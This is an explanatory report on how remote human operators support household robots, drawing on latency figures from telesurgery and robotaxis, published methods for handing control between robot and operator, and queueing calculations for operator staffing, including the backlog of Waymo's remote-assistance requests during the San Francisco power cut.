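Published latencies are hard to compare because some cover only the network and others the whole system. Wang and colleagues' figures cover only the network, while *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a total latency of 171 ms for an earlier series of operations over about 3,000 km. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, ask whether clinical claims about latency are over-optimistic. They may be, at least as a guide to everyday use, because these hospitals prepared carefully. Aldousari and colleagues, for instance, tested their connection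 repeatedly and operated when the network was not congested. A household robot may need help when the network is congested, such as in the evening when many people in the building are streaming films.

### The surgeon at the bedside

In Kuwait, an experienced robotic surgeon stayed in the operating theatre with a second console. The team had agreed that the local surgeon would take over if latency stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, if the video or sound failed, or if the patient became unstable. The local surgeon would also take over if there was a suspected cyberattack, a surgical complication or a fault in the robot. Switching control between the two consoles took less than five seconds.

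Backup connections make such takeovers less likely. During the first Kuwait operation, latency exceeded 300 ms a few times for a second or two. The system switched to its backup network, and the surgeon didn't notice the delays. Tai and colleagues used a dedicated line, commercial broadband and 5G, with automatic switching between them.

Even so, the remote surgeon can lose control because of faults outside the long-distance network. Near the end of Artifon and colleagues' first operation, a cable came loose at the patient's site and cut communication with the robot. The bedside surgeon finished the last ten minutes or so. In their fourth operation, the power failed briefly, but a backup supply kept the robot and the network running.

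Similar faults could easily happen in a home. A robot might unplug the router while vacuuming behind the sofa. In a power cut, the robot would keep running on its battery, but the router would probably shut down. A robot with its own mobile connection could still reach an operator in either case.

However, a second connection can't replace the bedside team, and a home usually has no such team. The resident may be at work, asleep or too frail to take a hot pan from the robot's hand. Even a healthy adult standing beside the robot may not know how to steer its arms. The robot's software therefore has to do part of the bedside surgeon's job, at least well enough to bring the robot to a safe state.

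For the same reason, home robots can't simply use the hospitals' limits. The surgeons in Kuwait could allow five minutes of high latency because a colleague was ready to step in at any moment. A household robot holding a glass should slow down as soon as the delay rises, and stop within a fraction of a second if commands no longer arrive.

### Delay in remote driving

The robotaxi companies' latencies are often higher than those in the surgical trial. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey gives a median one-way latency of about 150 ms from its US centres and 250 ms from abroad. According to Markey's office, May Mobility's latency is usually 100 to 140 ms, but the company reported a worst case of 500 ms, and Zoox's worst case was 333 ms. At Motional, information takes 300 ms to reach the operator, and the reply takes 80 ms. Tesla, whose operators can steer its cars, gave no figures.

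Markey's office warns that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove with latencies of 0, 150 or 300 ms. At 150 ms, latency made no significant difference. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse, especially when weaving between pylons, but they often coped in simple situations or at low speed.

In Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' simulator, 25 people drove with 100 or 300 ms of delay added to the 413 ms already in the system. With the longer delay, they reversed the steering wheel more often. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that this could be chance. With reasonably good video, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions. When the longer delay was combined with heavily compressed video, the researchers could no longer show that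 the speeds were equivalent, and drivers reported more mental demand and effort. A company that judges its operators only by how quickly they finish could miss this strain.

These studies are about remote steering. Waymo and Zoox say latency matters much less when the remote human only advises the car. Waymo calls teleoperation "far more sensitive to latency" than its own remote assistance. Zoox argues that its operators don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, because the car can stop safely without them.

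When a remote operator helps a self-driving car, most of the danger from delay comes from the seconds the operator spends thinking. If she takes five seconds to answer a question, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 7 metres in that time. Moving her from the US to the Philippines would add about 0.2 seconds to Waymo's round trip, during which the pedestrian would cover another 28 cm. Wherever the operator is, the car has to check its surroundings again before it moves.

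The argument is weaker when the software can't check the human's answer, as in the school-bus incident in Austin. It also doesn't apply to a household robot whose operator controls its hand directly. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous. When the operator only gives advice, limiting how old the picture can be when the robot acts would be more useful than limiting latency, because it would include the operator's thinking time.

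### Harm that arrives before help

Let h be the time between the first sign of danger and the harm, and T the total delay until the operator's correction takes effect. A handoff can prevent the harm only if h is greater than T. In the example at the start of this section, T is about 28 seconds if the robot has to call an operator and 0.65 seconds if the operator is already steering.

| Danger | Time before the harm | What can prevent it |
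|---|---|---|
| A glass slides off a worktop 90 cm high | 0.4 s | A reflex on the robot |
| A child runs at the arm from a metre away, at 2 metres a second | 0.5 s | A reflex on the robot |
| A stack of plates starts to lean | 5 s | The robot, or an operator who is already steering |
| A pan is about to boil over | 2 minutes | The robot, or an operator it calls now |

When h is shorter than T, calling for help makes things worse if it delays the robot's own response. In the earlier formula for the cost of asking, the probability of an answer in time is zero, so the robot waits and still needs its fallback.

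The robot therefore needs reflexes that run on its own computer and don't depend on the network. It should stop its hand when it touches something unexpected, tighten its grip when an object starts to slip, and keep its balance if someone bumps into it. If a reflex takes 0.05 seconds, a hand moving at 25 cm a second travels only 1.25 cm before it starts to brake. These reflexes must also work while an operator is steering, because the delay would keep her from seeing a child run into view in time. Similarly, after a Waymo car has a collision, the alert should reach an operator in about 0.1 seconds, but the car pulls over whether or not she confirms it.

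If the robot is carrying a heavy pan of oil and its grip begins to fail, a reflex such as tightening the hand may not be enough. In such cases, the robot should call an operator before the danger begins. Suppose operators answer 95% of calls within 60 seconds, and the other stages take about 8 seconds. The robot should then call almost 70 seconds before it needs help. If it allowed only for the average wait of 20 seconds, it would often need help before an operator answered.

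It would be safer still to leave the pan on the hob until an operator has connected and looked at the scene. That cuts her delay from 28 seconds to 0.65 seconds, but the company has to pay her to watch a task that will probably go well. The expense is justified for a pan of hot oil, assuming the robot should be lifting the pan at all, but not for a bowl of cereal.

### What the robot should do while it waits

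Robotaxi companies plan for operators who don't answer. Waymo's cars, for example, can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A home has no standard equivalent of pulling over, so the right safe state depends on where the robot is and what it is holding.

| When the robot needs help | What it should do before or during the wait |
|---|---|
| It is holding a glass or a plate | Set it down on a clear surface, well away from the edge |
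| It is holding a hot pan | Put it on a heatproof surface out of a child's reach, and stay nearby to warn people |
| It has turned on a tap or a hob | Turn it off |
| It is on the stairs | Move to the nearest landing or floor, then call |
| It is in a doorway or hallway | Move to one side so that people can get past |
| Someone is leaning on it | Stay still and support them until they let go |

A robot should put down whatever it is holding, then lower its arms and fold them close to its body. If it lowers its arms while still holding a bowl of soup, it will spill the soup. If the wait is likely to be long, a two-legged robot should also sit or lie down, as Tau's robots do in their safety mode.

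A good test of a safe state is whether the robot could stay in it all night. If its battery runs out, it shouldn't fall over, let go of anything or block the way to the front door. A robot that freezes halfway up the stairs fails this test, even if it stands still at first.

The robot also has to tell the resident what is happening. A useful message would be "The fork is stuck. I've called an operator, who should answer within two minutes." If the robot has left something hot or sharp within reach, it should mention that first. It should send the same message to the owner's phone if nobody is home, and keep the volume down if somebody is asleep.

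If nobody answers by the time limit, the robot should cancel the call and tell the resident what it has left unfinished. It can then move on to another chore it can do alone. Otherwise a problem such as a stuck fork could keep it from folding the laundry for the rest of the day.

### When the connection drops during teleoperation

Losing the connection while an operator is steering is more dangerous than waiting for her to answer, because the arm is already moving. If the robot kept following its last command at 15 cm a second, its hand would travel 75 cm in five seconds. Every command should therefore expire quickly. May Mobility told Markey in a letter that its system blocks expired commands.

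The times below are starting points for a manufacturer's tests.

| Time without a valid command | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Stops the hand, stops pushing or pulling, and keeps hold of any object |
| 2 s | Tells anyone nearby that it has lost contact with the operator |
| 5 s | Puts down what it is holding and lowers its arms |
| 1 minute | Moves out of the way, ends the session and messages the owner |

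At 15 cm a second, the hand moves 3 cm in the first 0.2 seconds. Stopping the hand is not enough if the operator was pulling on a fork, because a hand that holds its position may keep pulling just as hard. The robot should relax the arm but keep its fingers closed. If it is holding a hot pan, it should immediately start looking for somewhere to put the pan down instead of waiting five seconds.

The software called the operator because it couldn't do the chore, so it should not try to continue the chore alone. It should use only a few simple movements that the manufacturer has tested thoroughly, such as lowering an object onto a flat surface. So that it knows where to put the object, the robot should keep track of the nearest clear space while the operator works, because she may have just covered the worktop with plates.

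A backup connection should already be running when the main one fails, so that most interruptions last less than a second and cause only a brief pause. When the connection returns, the robot must discard any delayed commands. Otherwise it might carry out several seconds of old movements at once, in a kitchen that has changed since the operator sent them.

Some connections slow down without failing. If the round-trip delay rises above half a second, the robot could stop accepting direct control and allow only single commands, such as moving the hand back 5 cm. Each movement stops on its own, so a late correction matters less. If the connection gets even worse, the operator can still give advice.

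A company can test much of this by switching off the router while an operator is steering. It should do this once while the robot is holding a full glass, once while it is pulling on a stuck drawer, and once while it is standing on the stairs, with someone ready to catch it.

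## Taking over and giving control back

Even with a good connection, an operator needs a procedure for taking control of the robot and for giving it back. Suppose the robot is holding a wine glass and calls for help because it can't find room on the shelf. The operator who answers has been resting with her hands open. If the robot's hands copied hers as soon as she took over, it would drop the glass.

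### The steps of a takeover

1. The robot pauses its policy but keeps its balance and its grip. If the policy kept running, the arm would receive commands from two sources.
2. The operator sees live pictures, a replay of the last few seconds and the reason for the call, such as "no clear space on the shelf". The screen also shows what each hand is holding and whether anybody is near.
3. She moves her hands to match the robot's, which the screen shows next to her own.
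4. She confirms that she is ready, and the robot shifts gradually from its last command to hers.
5. The robot confirms on her screen that she has control, and a light or message tells anyone in the room.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a screen and the user's joystick to signal a change of control. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a person switches control with a foot pedal, and the system records the pedal's state at every step.

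A robot also has to discard old commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), if an operator keeps pushing the arm towards a forbidden zone, the robot returns the arm to its starting pose, discards her last target and waits until she authorises it to continue. If it kept the target, the arm could head straight back to the forbidden zone.

Switching control to a human takes time even when the operator is ready. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), taking manual control of a stopped industrial robot took 3 to 10 seconds across 20 trials. The correction itself may take no longer than the switch. When Weave's laundry robot, Isaac 0, can't handle a garment, a remote specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and then hands control back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

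### Matching the operator's hands to the robot's

The third and fourth steps are hardest for a humanoid with dexterous hands. *ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG, describes takeovers on a humanoid whose policy controls 50 joint values across its body and hands. A supervisor pauses the policy when she expects a failure. A second person, wearing motion-capture equipment and a VR headset, then copies the robot's posture as closely as he can, and the supervisor switches control to him. He can't match every joint exactly, so a command filter smooths the remaining difference to prevent sudden changes in the joint angles.

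Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, give a formula for this kind of smoothing. For the first two seconds, the robot's hand follows a mixture of its last command before the takeover and the operator's current command:

command = (1 − α) × last command + α × operator's command

During blending, α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over two seconds. Suppose the robot has bent a finger by 60 degrees and the operator has bent hers by 20. After half a second, α is 0.25 and the command is 50 degrees. After two seconds, the command is 20 degrees. The finger opens gradually instead of jumping, but a robot holding a glass would still drop it, so the hands still need to be aligned before blending begins.

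Another solution, used in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, is to copy only the change in the operator's pose since the takeover. The first command then equals the robot's current pose. If she bends her finger from 20 to 25 degrees, the robot bends its own from 60 to 65. The difference between the hands remains, however. When she opens her finger fully, to 0 degrees, the robot's finger is still bent by 40, and the robot may not let go of the glass.

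*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on a two-armed robot. When the robot jumped straight to the operator's pose (direct copying), it often dropped its tool or released the trigger of a drill. Copying changes in joint angles reduced the jump, but the fingers drifted into awkward positions. The paper's own method copies the movement of the fingertips and keeps the fingers from colliding. It cut the jump by 99.8% in a task with a bread clip. In ten trials of picking up small parts, the number of failed grasps fell from eight with direct copying to one. But a method that is safer at the moment of takeover can make fine work harder afterwards. With this one, operators pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under direct copying.

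Motorised controls avoid much of the problem. In Tang and Zhi (2026), *AutoIntervene*, the operator holds a pair of "leader" arms that move along with the robot's arms while the policy is in control, so they are already in the right position when she takes over. This works well for arms with simple grippers, but the system can't move the operator's fingers to match a robot hand in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues also let the operator rewind the robot to a point in the last five seconds, before the error grew. This could help if an arm has reached behind the wrong plate, but it can't undo a spill. The researchers left takeovers out of one task, rotating a marker in the hand, because they couldn't restore the marker's position. Before rewinding in a home, the robot would also have to check that nobody has stepped into the arm's earlier path.

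Even with this preparation, skilled operators in *ROVE* hesitated, pulled the hand back or took time to get used to the robot's posture. *ROVE* calls this the "adaptation stage". A household robot should move slowly during this stage, and its software should not treat a pause as a sign that the operator has finished.

### Why control bounces back and forth

The software may still not be ready to continue after the operator fixes the original problem. For example, freeing a fork resets the trigger that fires after two failed grasps, but the next fork may be caught in the same mesh. If the robot fails again a fraction r of the times it gets control back, each problem takes an average of 1/(1 − r) takeovers, which is two if r is 50% and five if r is 80%.

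*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) defines the burden on the operator as L × C + D, where L is the time per switch, C is the number of switches in either direction and D is the time she spends in control. If each switch takes 5 seconds, the burden is 90 seconds for five 8-second corrections but 50 seconds for a single 40-second correction.

One way to reduce switches between the robot and the operator is to use separate thresholds for handing over control and taking it back, much as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The robot hands over control when it predicts that its movements will differ from the operator's by more than the first threshold. It gets control back only when the actual difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. In three simulated tasks, this cut the number of switches by an average of 60% compared with an earlier method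 that used one threshold.

The cost of switching can also be part of the decision. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) returns control to the software only if this saves more than the switch costs. Suppose keeping the operator on for the rest of the cutlery costs $3, and switching costs $1. The robot should get control back only if its expected losses exceed the operator's by less than $2.

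Banik and Hovakimyan also treat the two directions differently. The human can take control without the software's approval, but must approve before the software takes it back. They tested their method on keeping a quadcopter at a set altitude, which is much simpler than unloading a dishwasher. The asymmetry makes sense in a home too, because an operator may see a child in the doorway whom the software hasn't detected.

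### AutoIntervene's separate test for returning control

Tang and Zhi's monitor decides in both directions. It stores images and movements from successful runs, compares the present situation with them several times a second and calculates two measures:

- Visual support is how closely the scene resembles moments from successful runs. The lowest similarity among the cameras counts, so a good match in one view can't hide a mismatch in another.
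- Action risk is how far the policy's next movements differ from what the robot did in those similar moments. The monitor scores each arm separately and uses the worse score.

The operator gets control if visual support is too low or action risk is too high in two checks in a row. While she steers, the policy keeps generating proposed movements in the background. The policy regains control once both measures are acceptable in two checks in a row.

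The thresholds come from successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on. Each takeover threshold is set so that 5% of the moments in those demonstrations would fail it. The return thresholds are stricter, with 30% of moments failing each one. The monitor searches only the current and later stages of the task while the policy is in control, but it searches every stage while the operator is in control, because she may have finished part of the job.

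Tang and Zhi tested the monitor on a task in which the robot had to open the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm, which made the robot's grasp fail, and in ten others they left it alone. They allowed at most five cycles of takeover and return per run. For comparison, they adapted LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, which measures novelty and uses the same threshold for takeover and return.

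| Method | Failures with a correct takeover | Takeovers that were correct | Correct takeovers followed by a correct return | Returns that were correct | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | No returns | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short recovery period | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long recovery period | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |
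| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | No takeovers | – | – | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0% |

RND-DAgger shows how often control can switch between the robot and the operator. It made eight correct takeovers, and if these were 16% of the total, it made 50 in ten runs, the most that the test allowed. Each time the policy regained control, a small rise in novelty could cross the same threshold and send control straight back to the operator. Making the robot wait longer before it regained control only delayed the next takeover.

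LazyDAgger, by contrast, never returned control to the robot. It does so only when the policy's actions match the operator's, and the two still differed after she had solved the problem.

Both of AutoIntervene's measures were necessary. Without visual support, it missed all ten failures, presumably because the policy kept reaching for where the box had been, and that movement looked normal. Without action risk, it still caught nine failures, but only five of the nine returns of control to the policy were correct, because the scene looked right again while the policy's next movement still looked wrong.

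Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The test also covered only one task, in a laboratory where the robot had practised. In an unfamiliar kitchen, visual support might always be low. The robot would then call for help immediately and never get control back, unless the company had first recorded successful runs in that kitchen.

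Over seven tasks, including packing the box used in this test, automatic switching also reduced the time the operator spent in control. The operator averaged 123 seconds per task with AutoIntervene and 180 seconds when a person chose when to switch. People tended to keep control after the robot had recovered. After two rounds of retraining on the corrections, policies succeeded in 80% of attempts with AutoIntervene and 68.6% when a person chose when to switch.

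### Conditions for a return in a home

AutoIntervene's two checks before a return can be a thirtieth of a second apart. A remote operator whose picture is half a second old would lose control before she could see why. A household robot should be slower and require all of the following:

- Any object in its hands is secure, and nobody is within reach.
- The cause of the call is gone. If the mesh has caught the other forks too, freeing one is not enough.
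- The software has looked at the scene again, and its planned movements have passed the stricter test for two seconds.
- The operator has agreed.

The remote operator should stay connected until the robot has completed its next grasp. If it calls again about the same problem, she should finish that part of the chore herself or leave it undone, because a third attempt would probably lead to another call.

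Requiring the remote operator's agreement to hand back control gives a company that wants recordings an easy way to prolong a session. If the software has passed the test for 30 seconds and the operator still wants to continue, the robot should ask the resident. If nobody is home, the session should end unless the owner has allowed longer sessions in advance.

### When the operator does only the grasp

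The robot doesn't have to hand over control completely. In *Assistron*, a vision-language-action model moves the arm to an object, and the user takes over for the grasp or release, where such models often fail. The robot hands over when a small network predicts contact from wrist-camera images and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

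The policy keeps running while the user steers. It generates movements that fit both its training and the joystick command, and a setting determines how closely it follows the user. This is better than averaging the policy's command with the user's. If the policy steers left around a cup and the user steers right, the average sends the robot straight into the cup.

Song and colleagues asked 17 novices to open a drawer and put four objects in their places.

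| Method | Share of the five subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with spoken instructions only | 13.7% | Reached the seven-minute limit |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |

Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick alone, but it needed joystick or spoken input only 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. Participants reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron but trusted it less than the joystick.

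Assistron's way of returning control would be risky with a remote operator. Once the user has finished the grasp and stops moving the joystick, the policy takes over immediately. That may be fine for someone sitting beside the robot, but a remote operator who stops sending commands may be thinking or may have lost her connection. The robot should never treat a lack of commands as agreement to return control.

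An operator who shares control of every grasp also can't leave between grasps, so this approach suits a planned session better than an unexpected call. In a call about a stuck fork, she could guide the hand to the handle and let the software carry the fork to the drawer.

### Corrections that make things worse

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that when an operator takes over, the robot was wrong and the operator was right. Eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The study then used a separately trained model of each task to estimate how much closer to success each movement brought the robot.

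The participants tended to step in when progress had stalled or reversed. The quality of the robot's latest movement was almost the same whether they stepped in or not. This supports treating stalled progress as a reason for the robot to call a human, although it predicts human takeovers only roughly. A model based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when people were intervening, but people were intervening in only 17.5% of the moments it flagged.

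Between 51.8% and 69.9% of the participants' corrections were better than what the robot was about to do. At the end of 30.1% of interventions, the robot was further from its goal than when the person took over. Participants also did worse when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the same tasks in full, perhaps because a correction starts from a situation that has already gone wrong.

These figures probably understate the value of a careful operator. The model measured only how quickly a movement led to success, so backing away from a wine glass before trying again would count as a bad move. The participants also steered with a simple controller that couldn't turn the robot's hand.

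Still, a handoff may have been unnecessary even if the operator frees the fork perfectly, so a company can't count every takeover as a prevented failure. To check whether the robot needed her, the company could replay such cases in simulation without her help, as Jiang and colleagues did with their exploring robot.

A robot also should not simply learn to imitate its operators. In *ROVE*, a policy trained to copy every intervention did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly, as the operators did in their first seconds of control. The researchers got better results by separating this adaptation stage from the recovery that followed and training the policy to favour movements that led to progress. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

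## How many robots one operator can serve: warehouses and queues

Sharing operators among all of a company's household robots is cheaper than giving each robot its own, but some robots then have to wait for help. Warehouses and shops already share operators this way, and their experience shows how many robots one person can look after when calls are short and mistakes do little harm.

### Parcels and cans

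Plus One Robotics makes software for robot arms that pick parcels for couriers such as FedEx and DHL. When the software's confidence in a pick is too low, it requests remote assistance from a worker called a crew chief. She sees what the robot sees and selects the next parcel, and the software calculates the movement. Chief executive Erik Nieves said in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that each intervention takes about six seconds and won't get much shorter.

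The arms make at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour. Nieves did not say how many picks need help. If 1% did, each arm would take up 90 seconds of a crew chief's time per hour, and one crew chief working without a pause could serve at most 40 arms. The calls can hardly get shorter, so the company can only raise that number by reducing how often the arms need help.

Robots from Telexistence, a Tokyo company, restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. About 60 workers in Manila monitor the robots around the clock, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. If a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot remotely to pick it up. One operator looks after up to 50 robots, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*.

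The operators intervene about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. This probably means 4% of items, because helping 50 robots for 4% of their working hours would take two operators. A robot handles up to 1,000 bottles and cans a day, according to The Robot Report, so 50 robots working at that rate would need help about 2,000 times a day, or 83 times an hour. One operator could keep up only if each intervention took less than 43 seconds. The operator would have more time on quieter days, or if the failure rate were the 2% implied by an earlier figure from NVIDIA.

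An operator may not always have to be a person. Plus One Robotics tested this in *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* by having Google's Gemini model choose the next parcel and comparing its choices with the crew chiefs'. Software could handle a sudden rush of calls without extra staff. But agreement with a crew chief is an imperfect test, because a different parcel might have been just as easy to pick. A second model may also misread the same pictures that confused the first.

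### Why mistakes cost little there

The parcel arms work in a fixed place and handle only packaged goods. The drinks robot runs on a track and uses a shelf map the company recorded in advance. Neither normally has a child or pet within reach, and if the drinks robot drops a can, little is lost beyond the time it takes to pick it up.

Stopping also causes little disruption. When a Plus One arm picks up two parcels by mistake, the software can run the conveyor backwards and send them to a reject bin. The arm carries on with other parcels, and an employee sorts out the rejected ones later. In the decision rule, s, the cost of stopping, is therefore close to zero.

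The same approach could work in homes. A robot unloading a dishwasher could leave anything it isn't sure about in a tray on the worktop, finish the rest, and ask about the tray later. This works for a dish with an unfamiliar shape, but not for a pan of hot oil, which can't safely be left until later.

The six-second call is harder to match in a home. A crew chief can choose a parcel with one click, but to free a stuck fork, a household operator has to take full control of the robot and then hand it back. A household operator will therefore serve far fewer robots than a crew chief, even if each robot calls no more often.

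### How long a robot waits

Suppose 50 household robots each call four times an hour, and each call takes one minute. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, or enough for 3.33 operators. Four operators could keep up if the calls were evenly spaced, but calls arrive at random, so sometimes six robots call in the same minute and sometimes none do.

The Erlang C formula, which telephone companies have long used to staff their exchanges, gives the wait when both the arrivals and the lengths of calls are random. Let c be the number of operators, t the average length of a call and a the amount of work, here 3.33. The probability that a call has to wait is

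C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The mean wait is then C × t/(c − a). With four operators, C is 0.66 and c − a is 0.67, so the wait is 0.66 × 60/0.67, or about 59 seconds.

| Operators | Share of their time spent on calls | Calls that have to wait | Mean wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 59 s | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 12 s | 6% |
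| 6 | 56% | 15% | 3 s | 1% |

The last two operators cut the wait by 95%, but all six are now idle between calls nearly half the time. A manager who looks only at how busy they are might send two of them home. Telexistence's operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, so keeping spare operators costs much less there than in California.

Larger fleets need fewer operators per robot, because busy moments in some homes coincide with quiet ones in others. For 100 robots, ten operators rather than twelve are enough to keep the mean wait at 3 seconds. Shorter calls help even more. If each call took six seconds, as in a parcel warehouse, a single operator could serve all 50 robots with a mean wait of 3 seconds. If each took five minutes, the company would need at least 17 operators, or about one for every three robots.

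If the robots start calling twice as often, they create 6.67 operators' worth of work. Six operators can't keep up, and in the formula the queue grows without limit. A real queue would stop growing, because a robot waiting for help can't call again. Allowing for this, the mean wait for 50 robots would settle at about 38 seconds, more than ten times as long as before. If they called three times as often, about 14 of them would be waiting at any moment, each for more than two minutes.

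The formula also assumes that calls arrive independently. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied what happens when they arrive in batches. They considered a driverless car that simulates several versions of the road ahead and sends them all to remote staff at once. They found that batches have a "pronounced effect" on the service, and proposed having enough staff to keep the chance of an overload below a target. If twelve one-minute calls reach six free operators at once, half the robots wait a minute, even if the operators have nothing to do for the rest of the hour.

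### Robotaxi staffing

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, according to its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some would have been parked or charging. One agent can cover that many because an exchange usually lasts only seconds. Waymo plans staffing by city and time of day but treats the exact ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. It declined to give the ratio at a San Francisco hearing in March, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

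Ratios like this depend on cars needing help at different times. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. It assumes each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Americans drive 101 billion hours a year, so on average about 11.5 million vehicles are on the road at once, or about 600 per operator. If they all needed help at the same time in an emergency, the last would wait about 50 hours, even with every operator on duty.

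### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

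Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above the usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

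Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It also said that the power cut had affected local connectivity and delayed confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*).

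The overload spread to Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

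Koopman's description fits the timeline, but the design of the requests contributed too. Waymo's cars usually resolve a request themselves before an agent answers, but at the dark junctions, cars that had requested confirmation waited for it. Such a check normally takes a few seconds. When hundreds of cars need one on the same evening, requests from one junction can delay the answer to a car blocking an ambulance at another.

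Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This doesn't have to make the cars less careful, because a known power cut is further evidence that a light is really off. That evidence would justify more confidence even if every remote agent were free.

### When many homes call at once

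Household robots could overload their operators in similar ways. After a bad software update, thousands of robots might stop recognising forks on the same morning. A company can limit the damage by updating a few hundred robots first and watching how often they call for help. If calls about forks triple, the company should restore the old software instead of relying on operators to handle the extra calls.

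The evening peak is easier to predict. Many households want the table cleared and the dishwasher loaded between seven and nine. The company can schedule more operators for those hours or have robots leave the laundry until later. It can also use operators in other time zones, although distance adds delay when they have to steer a robot.

A regional power cut would be worse. Kitchens would go dark, and robots with their own mobile connections would all call over a crowded network. Most should enter a safe state and wait for the power to return, without calling anyone. A robot holding something hot may still need an operator, and it would reach one sooner if the others stayed out of the queue.

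Failures can also start at the operators' end, as when heat shut down the equipment of Tau's pilot. Waymo has four centres and automatically moves work to another if one fails. A small company with a single office would need an arrangement with another company, or robots that can do without operators for an afternoon.

### Who gets the next free operator

Answering calls in the order they arrive is simple, but a robot holding a hot pan might then have to wait behind one with a stuck fork. How a company assigns its operators can make a large difference. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that shared human supervisors and learned from their help. The best method of assigning people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the methods they compared it with.

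Ranking the calls by urgency is better than taking them in the order they arrive, but it isn't perfect. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several software agents that share one person. They proved that no ranking which scores each task separately is always optimal, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was within 0.07% of the minimum on average, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

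Two features of their model would suit a home. An agent can ask early and do other work until the answer comes, so a robot could ask where the bowls go while it is still putting away the cups. An agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself, which frees the person to help another agent. In the model, though, waiting is never dangerous. A company should keep an operator in reserve for urgent calls, such as those about a hot pan or a person in the way. If it held back one of the six operators in the earlier example, the mean wait for ordinary calls would rise from 3 seconds to about 12.

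Someone in the home could also help with some of the robot's problems. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that divides robots' problems between remote and local people, taking into account their other tasks. A local person can move a cable off the floor, which a remote operator may be unable to do. But residents bought or hired the robot to save themselves work, so a company shouldn't use them as unpaid staff whenever it is short of operators.

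### The threshold when operators are busy

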